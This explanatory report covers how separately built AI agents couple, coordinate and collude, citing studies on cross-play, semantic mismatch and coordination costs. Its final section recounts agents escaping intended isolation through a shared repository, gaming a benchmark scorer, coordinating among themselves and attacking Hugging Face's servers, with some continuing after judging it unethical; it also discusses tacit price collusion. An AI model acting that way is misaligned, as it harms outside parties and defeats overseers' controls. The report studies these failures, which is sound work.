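# Coupled AI agents: how separately built agents coordinate, collude and resist separation

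## What is a system of separately built agents, and what joins them?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting, and observing the result. Agents from different makers have begun to interact directly. For example, a company's purchasing agent may request a quote from a supplier's sales agent, although neither company helped build the other's software. When such agents are linked so that what one does changes what another does, they form a system of separately built agents. Nobody designed the whole system, and its behaviour depends on the links as much as on the agents. The subject covers whether these agents can work together, when they do so in ways that harm others, and why removing one is hard.

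### Agents and the people they act for

Most current agents are built around a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government by the research group Gradient Institute, divides such an agent into three parts: a model that plans, a harness that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it, and a scaffold that adds tools, memory and other services. A system is an agent if it plans, acts and observes in a loop, so a chess engine counts but a language model that fills in one step of a fixed procedure does not. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that the line is not always clear.

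An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principal is often not the agent's maker. For example, a firm can rent a sales agent from a software company, and the agent still acts for the firm.

Agents are separately built when their makers designed or trained them without reference to one another. Two other arrangements look similar from outside. In the first, a single designer plans the whole team. An insurer might have one agent sort incoming claims and pass the claim number, policy number, date and amount, in fixed fields, to a second agent that assesses them. The designer chose the fields and can test both agents. In the second, all the agents are copies of one agent, as when a coding tool starts several workers from the same specification to handle parts of a job in parallel. Each copy has its own context and acts as a distinct agent, but a flaw in the specification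 appears in every copy.

Agents from different makers have no common plan or specification. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with different principals may never have trained together, so each has to generalise from its experience with other partners. Two firms that have never spoken can still build their agents on the same commercial model. Experimenters mostly pair copies of one model, or agents that one developer made, so their results apply to separately built agents only if there is some reason to think the shared origin made no difference.

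### Four firms and an order of glass jars

Suppose a jam maker buys glass jars every week. Its purchasing agent asks the sales agents of two rival glassworks, Supplier A and Supplier B, for quotes. It then orders from one supplier and books the delivery with a haulage company's freight agent. A different software firm built each of the four agents.

Both glassworks post their list prices on public web pages, and each sales agent reads the other glassworks' page before it quotes. Both also send goods to their other customers with the same haulier, which has a limited number of trucks. Each order has a record that the purchasing agent, the freight agent and the winning supplier's sales agent can all read and edit. The two sales agents run on the same commercial language model, although their makers have had no dealings with each other. The purchasing agent and the freight agent each run on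 a different model.

### How one agent comes to affect another

Coupling is any link through which one agent's behaviour changes another's. The simplest kind is a direct message, written in ordinary prose or in fixed fields. With prose, the receiver may have to guess at missing details. Reid and colleagues imagine a company chatbot that passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent as a sentence, without a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had been a form, the empty fields would have stopped the booking. The company can introduce a form because both agents belong to it. A form helps less between companies, because a field marked "deadline" may mean different things to the sender and the receiver. In the jar order, "Thursday"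 might be the day the jars leave the glassworks or the day they reach the jam factory.

Delegating work connects agents more closely than sending a message does, because the receiving agent then acts on somebody else's authority. The freight agent that accepts the jam maker's delivery may pass one leg of it to another haulier's agent, which may delegate in turn. According to Reid and colleagues, receiving agents tend to assume that a request from upstream has been approved, which is dangerous wherever nobody checks at each step that the principal authorized it. The delegated job also continues after the exchange that started it has ended.

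Shared memory and files couple agents that may never address each other, because one agent reads what another writes. If the freight agent enters a wrong pallet count in the order record, the purchasing agent may schedule the filling line around it, and the sales agent may bill for it. Three systems then agree on the number, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Reid and colleagues describe this process, in which a false entry becomes the accepted version as each agent adapts to how the others have treated it.

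A shared market can couple agents that don't even have a file in common. Hammond and colleagues recount how, in 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to one another until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. The bots were far cruder than today's agents and the episode did no harm, but it shows that agents can become coupled just by reacting to a public number. A shared physical or digital resource can also couple agents. If several agents draw on one daily allowance of paid requests to an online service, heavy use by some can stall the rest until the allowance resets. Sharing trucks, reservoir water or space on a power line couples agents in the same way. Reid and colleagues call such indirect links substrate coupling, where the substrate is the medium the agents share, and they stress that it operates whether or not any agent has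 a model of the others.

So two agents can be coupled without ever exchanging a message. A map of a system based on its message logs will be incomplete, and it may miss the most important links.

Agents that share an underlying model are an awkward case because they may act alike although neither has affected the other. On a strict reading, that is not coupling. Hammond and colleagues point out that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. There are still good reasons to count a shared model as coupling. If the model's maker issues an update, both sales agents may change their behaviour on the same day, and blocking all contact between them would not stop them acting alike. Hammond and colleagues also raise the possibility, without settling it, that agents derived from one model can predict each other more easily. A firm cannot easily find out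 whether the link exists. Unless some agreement requires disclosure, the jam maker has no way to learn which model a supplier's agent uses.

Using different models gives less protection against shared errors than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and others, in which two models that both got an answer wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The models were not agents in contact with one another, so the figure measures how similar their errors were and does not directly measure joint behaviour.

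With these forms in hand, it is possible to mark every coupling among the four agents in the jar order.

| Pair of agents | Messages and delegated work | Shared record | Shared market or resource | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent and each sales agent | Quotes and orders | Order record, for the supplier that wins | Jar prices | No |
| Purchasing agent and freight agent | Delivery booking | Order record | Truck space | No |
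| Each sales agent and freight agent | Collection times, bookings for other customers | Order record, for the supplier that wins | Truck space | No |
| Supplier A's and Supplier B's sales agents | None | None | Jar prices and truck space | Yes |

Each sales agent's prices move the other's, and its bookings can leave the other without a truck, even though the two have no channel between them. One company's software update can also affect both. None of the four firms intended to create these links.

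### How agents from different makers connect in late 2026

Until recently, a developer who wanted two companies' agents to exchange work had to write custom code for that pair. Two open standards now replace much of that code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. Both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that oversees open standards for agents.

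MCP is the older of the two. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 and handed it to the foundation in December 2025. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls the specification of 28 July 2026 the largest revision since the launch. The revision made the protocol stateless, meaning that every request carries what the server needs to handle it, so no session has to stay open between requests. A server that has to remember something across calls gives the agent an explicit reference to pass back later. According to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, and the project will wait at least twelve months between retiring a feature and removing it.

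Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation that August. By 12 November, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026).

An exchange begins with an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that a firm usually puts at a standard web address. It lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how a caller must prove its identity. In the jar order, the purchasing agent would read the freight agent's card, authenticate itself and send a request. The freight agent could answer at once or open a task with its own identifier. A task can pause for more information or for credentials, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The purchasing agent receives only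 what the freight agent returns, and has no access to its reasoning, memory or tools. This protects the haulier's business, but it also means the jam maker can't inspect the agent it depends on.

The roles of MCP and A2A are less distinct than their labels suggest. Rijo reports that the advertising industry's reference agents for buying and selling mainly use MCP and keep A2A for conversational queries. Some products are built on both protocols. Gilbane's *Adobe integrates agentic CX Enterprise Coworker into AI platforms* (2026) describes one of them, Adobe's marketing agent, which runs inside other companies' platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot.

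It is harder to establish how much separately built agents work together this way. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and describes live uses, such as Huawei's phone assistant handing long tasks to agents inside other apps. A week earlier, Reid and colleagues had published findings from Australian consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, where deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Agents of different colleagues mostly encountered each other in shared documents, calendars and code. The foundation has a standard to promote, and organisations can support a standard without using it daily. The consultations covered only a selection of firms. The connectors seem ready and widely available, but heavy traffic between different companies' agents still seems confined to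 a few settings.

The protocols also don't cover the hardest part of a purchase, which is agreeing on a binding price. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) observes that this is much harder than letting agents find each other, which is fairly easy. A hotel guest has a maximum price and the hotel has a minimum, and neither wants to reveal theirs. In Cognizant's design, an ordinary rule-based program called the Arbiter takes the buyer's terms and the seller's sealed bid and determines whether a deal is possible. The buyer must then separately approve the deal. Cognizant built both sides of the demonstration itself, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how agents from unrelated firms would perform with it.

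### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of connected agents by two things: whether cooperation between them is desirable, and how far their goals agree.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate by agents that share a goal, meaning that they rank the outcomes in the same way. The purchasing agent and the freight agent roughly share a goal when both aim to have the jars at the factory on Thursday morning, but they can still fail if one works to the dispatch date and the other to the arrival date. Two sales agents pursuing the same contract have matching goals but do not share one, because only one of them can win.

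When agents fail to coordinate, the cause is often a mismatch of conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting together, and it works only if everyone picks the same one. Hammond and colleagues tested this by tuning one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and another to pull left, following Indian rules. Given the same descriptions of road scenes, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models. Because one team made both agents from the same model and gave them clashing rules, the test shows what happens when conventions differ, but not how often they differ between separately built agents.

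Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, meaning that some other outcome would have left at least one party better off and none worse off. Suppose the jam maker would pay up to 30 pence a jar and Supplier A would accept as little as 26. Any price in between suits both, so if the two agents haggle until the offer lapses, that is conflict, even though neither has behaved aggressively. The definition covers wars as well as failed sales like this one.

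Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or breaks the rules set for the agents. If both sales agents hold their price at 34 pence when competition would have brought it down to 27, they are cooperating, and the jam maker pays 7 pence more. They might do this without any agreement or message, just by watching each other's posted prices, which is called tacit collusion.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents become better at communicating and reasoning about one another. But greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want. They infer this from the structure of the problem and present no measurements. Their scheme deliberately leaves out failures caused by an agent that is incompetent or has been taken over by an attacker, which can bring down a system whatever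 the agent's goals are. They treat these cases separately.

### Three tiers of governance

The options for dealing with these failures depend on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share, and the power to enforce rules decreases from the first tier to the third. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, and trust depends on knowing where each agent came from. Under federated governance, several organisations control their own agents but accept shared rules, which they either agree among themselves or accept as a platform's terms. In open environments, there is no common authority, and an agent has to verify a counterpart's claims or treat it as untrusted.

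Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a tier through its own decision about where to deploy, regardless of technical capability. Their warning about customers and suppliers is in slight tension with this. A firm may build a service for human callers and classify it as fully under its control. If a customer then sends an agent to make the call, the system includes an agent the firm does not govern, without any decision by the firm.

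The jar order can move between tiers in the same way. If all four firms trade through one purchasing portal and have signed its terms, the arrangement is federated. The portal can require a common format for orders, define "delivery date" for everyone, and name an arbitrator for disputes. But suppose the freight agent then passes a load to another agent, which it found through a public Agent Card and whose owner hasn't signed the terms. The order is now partly in an open environment, and the jam maker may not find out until the jars fail to arrive.

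## Can agents that were never designed together coordinate?

Separately built agents can coordinate in some settings, but an agent's success with familiar partners doesn't reliably predict its success with strangers. Developers usually train and test a cooperative agent in self-play, where it plays with its training partner, often a copy of itself. In cross-play, it plays with an agent from a different training run or developer. When the freight agent in the jar order hands a load to another haulier's agent that it found online, the two are in cross-play, which their developers may never have tested.

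### Why practice with one partner does not carry over

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In two-player games like these, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does, as Hammond and colleagues explain. The designer therefore doesn't need to know who the opponent will be. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because they often have many good solutions and each one works only if the partner has chosen it too.

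Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compared how well agents played Hanabi with their training partners and with agents trained separately. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and share information through a limited supply of hints about colour and number. The top score is 25. The team trained 12 agents with the same self-play method, varying only the random starting point and the shape of the neural network. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with one another.

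Each agent had developed a private code with its training partner. One used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner read the hint as "play your second card". A single laboratory built all 12 agents with the same method, so this was an easy test of coordination between unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues argue that agents that fail it are unlikely to succeed with partners produced by a different process.

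### The lever game

A simpler game isolates the cause. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point, the best they can do is guess, which gives an expected score of 0.1. In a second version, one lever is worth 0.9 points and the other nine are still worth 1.

Self-play agents settle on one of the nine identical levers, because each of those scores 1 and the odd lever scores 0.9. They always match their training partners, so they score 1 together. But nothing distinguishes the nine levers from each other, so another training run may settle on any of them. Two agents from separate runs therefore match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. The odd lever is the only one that both agents can single out without having trained together. If both choose it, they score 0.9, roughly eight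 times as much.

Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called other-play. It relies on symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping lever 3 with lever 7. Self-play maximises a pair of strategies' joint score, J(π₁, π₂), whereas other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. In practice, each agent trains on its own shuffled version of the game. If an agent always pulls lever 3, its partner's "lever 3" could be any of the nine interchangeable levers, so it scores 0.11 on average. Shuffling does not affect the 0.9 lever, so both agents learn to pull it.

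The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so the team shuffled them. Average cross-play scores rose from 2.52 to 15.32, with almost no loss in self-play. The best version, which also learned to predict which cards were safe to play, reached 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-play works only if the designer knows the game's symmetries and the partner's designer used the same method or reached the same strategy in some other way. An other-play agent paired with one that habitually pulls lever 3 scores nothing. The two firms must therefore agree on how to train their agents, though no longer on which lever to pull. In this setting, which researchers call zero-shot coordination, designers may agree beforehand on a general learning rule, but their agents meet without having communicated or adapted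 to each other.

Two firms could follow the same method faithfully and still produce incompatible agents, because the method may leave some choices open. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a lever game with two rounds, in which each agent sees the other's first choice before making its second. If the agents match in the first round, they could both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. These plans score equally well under other-play, since neither depends on how the levers are labelled. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they are certain to choose different levers.

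### Joining a team of strangers

In zero-shot coordination, an agent can't learn about its partner while they work together. In 2010, Stone and others posed a related problem, ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to join teammates without coordinating beforehand. A typical example is a robot that joins an existing football team. The robot can watch its teammates and adjust to them, but it can't assume they were designed to work with unfamiliar agents.

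One approach is to infer what type of partner the agent is dealing with. Suppose the jam maker's purchasing agent thinks that a new supplier is equally likely to treat a delivery date as the day of dispatch or the day of arrival. Jars ordered for Thursday arrive on Friday. If this happens nine times in ten with dispatch-date suppliers and one time in ten with arrival-date suppliers, the agent should be 90% confident that this is a dispatch-date supplier, and it can order a day earlier next time. Here the agent learns from a late delivery, but if the partner were another car at a junction, the same kind of mistake could cause a crash. The method also fails if the partner's real habit is missing from the list of types, or if the partner is changing its habits at the same time.

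Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners, so that a private code with any one of them is of little use. This works only if the partners' conventions differ. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents on Hanabi, and cross-play scores stayed poor. They point out that the approach would also fail in the lever game, because a population that learns together can settle on one arbitrary lever just as a pair can.

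Communication is the most direct solution if there is time. Agents that share a goal have no reason to deceive each other, so one can announce what it will do and the others can adapt. Hammond and colleagues note that the agents must first recognise that they need to coordinate, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation.

In their driving experiment, one copy of GPT-3.5 followed American rules, another followed Indian ones, and the two could not communicate. GPT-4 wrote the training examples for each set of rules, and the researchers checked them by hand. A vision model described each road scene in words, and both drivers received its description before choosing an action. Since they had the same description and aim, their conflicting conventions explain most of their failures to clear a path. The untuned copies probably did well because they shared the same habits, although similar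 habits can also produce joint behaviour that nobody intended.

Sharing habits doesn't help agents coordinate when they need to do different things. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other through. Yielding works well with an assertive human driver, but it produced a standoff between two equally cautious cars from the same company.

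### Does a common language remove the problem?

Language models are trained on much of the same human writing, so agents built on them might default to the same conventions without discussing them. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a two-move game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can switch on a light for Bob or leave it off, and neither choice loses her points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or passes and gains half a point.

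Alice and Bob score 10 if they agree on what the light means and lose 10 if they disagree. Removing the wall guarantees 5, because Bob can then see the animal. If Bob always guesses and the two share a convention with probability p, signalling scores 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 5 only when p is above 0.75. Two strangers have no basis for that much confidence, since "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good rules.

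In one game between models from different makers, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and used the light to mean cat, after acknowledging in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, judged that the natural meaning was dog. Across the mixed pairings, scores fell well below the available 5 points. Each pairing played only ten games, so the individual scores are rough estimates, but the pattern matches how the models behaved when the team tested them individually.

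A shared model did not reliably help either. Two copies of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lost points in 53% of their games. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of trials, down from about 75%. Instead it turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. The instruction made the model behave as if a shared convention existed when none did.

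More recent models have not settled the matter. The researchers also varied how much reasoning three of them did before acting, and recorded how often each removed the wall as Alice:

| Model and maker | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal but hardly helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy that stronger models missed. General ability therefore poorly predicts performance in this game.

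Labels can also cause disagreement in a game that would have none without them. In a variant of the lever game, one lever paid 1.01 points, slightly more than the rest, and a different lever was marked with a big red arrow, so both stood out. Hayler and colleagues had models from five makers write programs to play the game. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the higher payment. An agent trained with other-play would also have chosen the higher payment, because other-play ignores labels.

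The labels did help in other games. Where the names of cards and actions suggested only one obvious pairing, programs from different makers matched almost perfectly. Language models that chose their own moves also did as well as people in a game where players give hints by resemblance. A common language gives separately built agents more to coordinate on, but they still have to pick out the same cue and give it the same weight.

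### When both sides say "confirmed"

Unlike Alice and Bob, most agents in business can talk to each other, but they can still use the same word for different commitments, a problem called semantic divergence. Suppose the freight agent tells the jam maker's purchasing agent that a delivery is "confirmed". In the haulier's software, the word applies to any request that has entered the planning queue, but the purchasing agent takes it as a promise of a truck. Comparing the two systems' records wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding, because both contain the same word. It is discovered only when no truck arrives. An unfamiliar word would be safer because it might prompt the purchasing agent to ask what it means.

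*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a misunderstanding between two copies of xAI's grok-3. The agents had to find a route through a maze, each using a map with about half the squares hidden. One gave positions as row then column, and the other read them as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the opening messages gave no hint of the mismatch. The agents then disagreed about what was in the squares between. If two copies of one model can misunderstand a pair of numbers, firms that define a delivery date differently have little reason to assume their agents will understand each other.

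In the maze study, nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, even though most could solve the mazes. The opening message seemed to make a large difference. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, naming the starting square and asking for the information it lacked. GPT-4.1-mini, which did far worse in pairs, explained its map symbols but never fixed a way of describing positions. Letting a stronger model write the first few messages before handing over to a weaker one closed much of the gap. For the jar order, this suggests tying each term to something both firms can observe, such as a truck at the factory gate by 8 a.m. on Thursday.

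Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied where such conversations break down. They gave 11 models from seven providers 32 puzzles that a single agent could usually solve, and compared each model's solo score with the score of two copies that each held part of the information. The weakest models scored roughly half as well in pairs as they did alone. In the failed conversations, agents made claims that neither had evidence for, did not ask for missing facts, did not combine what they knew before deciding, or accepted an answer without working through it again. Several of these errors usually occurred together.

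Instructing the agents to avoid all four errors recovered an average of about 38% of the lost performance, plus or minus 14 points (95% margin of error). So part of the loss came from how the agents talked, not from an inability to solve the puzzles. The instructions are easy to add, but both agents need them, and a firm can instruct only its own agents.

Only three of the pairings in the study mixed different models, and all three matched a strong model with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 with a copy of itself and 0.73 with GPT-4.1-nano, whichever spoke first. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35, so the mixed pair beat the midpoint of the two same-model scores, 0.61, but fell well short of the stronger model's score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 0.80 with a copy of itself to 0.72–0.73 with GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-5 dropped the most, from 0.93 to 0.71–0.76. It has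 the same maker as GPT-4.1-nano, which gave the pair no apparent advantage, though one pair is very little evidence. The test is also better evidence about unequal ability than about unfamiliarity, because one team wrote the instructions for every agent.

In these puzzles, stronger models consistently lost less by working in pairs, which fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will fade as agents improve. The results of the cat and dog game suggest the opposite. The most likely explanation is that capable agents can repair a misunderstanding when they have time to talk, but this helps much less when they must guess a convention in one move. Neither study shows what happens when two firms independently write their agents' instructions, tools and definitions.

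### Agreeing on a rule in advance

Developers who can't foresee every situation might still agree on a general principle. Hayler and colleagues wrote one in plain language and added it to each agent's instructions. It essentially told agents to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. With this rule, the mixed pairs in the cat and dog game consistently removed the wall and scored 5. The rule serves the same purpose as other-play's common training method but requires no retraining, so even a firm that rents its model could adopt it. A purchasing portal, such as one the four jar firms might share, could include the rule in its terms.

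The same caution lowers scores when agents meet repeatedly. In a ten-round version of the game, with levers and shapes in place of the animals and the light, partners can learn from early rounds what a signal means. Without the rule, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the rule, both pairs took the safe option every time and scored 50. The rule stopped them from developing a convention they could otherwise have developed. Each pair was two copies of one model, so although the scores show that agents can learn a convention during play, they don't show how quickly separately built agents would do so.

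In another game, two agents had to cross a fragile bridge that collapsed if both stayed on it too long. The rule stopped the collapses between copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, and their average score improved sharply. But the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30%, because each agent now waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues consider excessive caution the better way to fail. That seems right for bridges and cars, but with a weekly jar order, a few early mistakes are probably acceptable if they lead to a lasting convention.

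The researchers also had a language model search for a better rule. The rule it found was to prefer actions that would still make sense under several readings of the situation. It was about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten version and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the gains were modest when models from different makers were paired.

### What coordination costs

Coordination takes time and money even when it succeeds. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (Zettl and Gosmar, 2026) measured this overhead in 2,430 runs on 135 programming tasks. It compared a single call to a strong model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a chain of three agents that planned, wrote and reviewed the code. The agents passed their work through the Open Floor Protocol, a standard for conversations between agents from different vendors.

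The protocol took a median of 7.2 milliseconds per handoff, or 0.11% of the total time. This is a lower bound, since all the agents ran on one machine and did not have to prove their identities. Dividing the work added far more time and cost. With the strong model in all three roles, the chain cost 3.22 times as much as the single call, took 3.24 times as long and solved no more tasks. Each agent had to read the context again, and together they generated almost three times as much text.

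Giving the easier roles to a cheaper model can recover some of this expense. Suppose the chain generates α times as much text as a single call, the cheap model writes a fraction f of that text, and its price is r times the strong model's. Counting only generated text, the chain saves money only if α[(1 − f) + fr] is less than 1, which means f must exceed (α − 1) / [α(1 − r)]. With α at 2.95 and r at 0.025, the cheap model has to write at least 68% of the text.

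Zettl and Gosmar gave the planning and reviewing to Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote 74% of the text. The mixed chain cost 61% less than the uniform one, but its success rate was 6.7 percentage points lower, and it cost 27% more than the single call. The formula had left out the text that each agent must read. Haiku also reasoned at greater length than Opus had in the same roles, which raised α to 4.10 and the break-even share to about 78%. The researchers found it more promising to choose one model for each whole task. A perfect chooser would have solved 94.3% of the runs at half the strong model's cost per solved task.

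Both models came from Anthropic, and one team designed the whole chain, so the experiment measures the overhead of dividing work, not the difficulty of coordinating agents that were designed separately. The jam maker also can't follow its main advice, to use a single call where one will do, because the glassworks will not reveal its lowest acceptable price and the haulier will not open its bookings to a customer's model. When the information belongs to different firms, their agents have to exchange messages, and checking that they mean the same thing by "confirmed" adds to the overhead.

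## When do connected agents start acting together without being told to?

The coding agents in the last experiment worked together because their designers had given each one a role. But agents can start working together without being asked, even if their developer has tried to keep them apart. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was emergent coordination, which is joint behaviour that arises from interaction and that no designer or principal specified.

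Four conditions were present in this incident and in a similar one that began two months earlier. The agents shared a place that several of them could read and write, they had similar goals, each could gain from what the others had found out, and what they wrote lasted longer than any one agent's run. In the jar order, both sales agents would gain from higher prices, but they have nowhere to leave each other a note. They would have such a place if the haulier added a comments field to its bookings that every customer's agent could read. Both incidents involved agents that did coordinate, so they don't show how often agents keep working alone when all four conditions are met.

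### From a request for help to an attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account of the July incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

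On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken in the intended way. The agents ran in separate containers, but they all fetched software from the same internal package repository, which did not separate one user's activity from another's. Agents searching for a way around an impossible task noticed traces of other agents in the repository.

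On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a message in the repository asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

The agents kept going because they had misread the paper that describes ExploitGym. They assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, and METR's understanding is that the calculated flag would have earned full marks. Copies of one model are likely to misread a document in the same way, and agents already on the board passed the misreading on to newcomers.

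About ten hours after the board appeared, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and the new agent became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

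Hugging Face became a target because it hosted records of other agents' attempts at similar tests. On 11 July, one agent posted a confirmed way to read files from the company's servers, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. In the early hours of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files but had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

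Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, although all of them had access to the repository. Those that did had usually received an impossible task, which suggests that needing help mattered as much as being able to ask for it. But METR examined only agents that had used the board, so it could not compare them with the others.

An earlier episode shows that agents can begin coordinating without inheriting anything from previous agents. On 26 June, agents were already leaving each other messages in the same repository. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July while it dealt with a security problem, which erased every message. New agents started on the evening of 7 July, and by 17:00 on 8 July some of them had set up a board again. Lasting memory seems to have mattered more for what the agents could achieve than for whether they started coordinating. PHASEONE10841's notes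 remained after its run ended, and a wave of agents that found the board after 13 July adopted methods that earlier agents had left there.

### Why the agents joined in

METR used AI agents to label the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
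|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer, and less about stealing answers. The table alone supports this only weakly, because nearly as many agents were also looking for solutions or earlier attempts. When each agent was labelled with one main reason, around 60% were labelled as trying to understand the scorer and roughly 30% as looking for solutions or earlier attempts. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate. Only a quarter of the agents cited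 an assignment or a division of labour, so most appear to have joined because of what they read on the board, without being told to.

Some agents helped the others study the scorer, though a mistake might make them fail their own tasks. No agent could observe the scorer alone, because scoring began only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped. With the board, an agent could arrange for a report to reach the others after it stopped. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered, and the main coordinator later had other agents recruit more volunteers. Early on 11 July, one report revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer. METR lists this kind of experiment among the things a lone agent could not have done, however long it ran.

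METR found that the agents' reasoning showed a general inclination to help "peers", and saw no sign of agents free-riding on others' work. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. METR did not investigate this further, but the source of the inclination matters for separately built agents. If it came from OpenAI training its agents to collaborate, a supplier's agent might not be inclined to help a rival's agent. If it is a by-product of training agents to be helpful in general, it could appear between agents from any makers.

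Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another left Hugging Face's machines running when it could have shut them down, but kept using access it should not have had.

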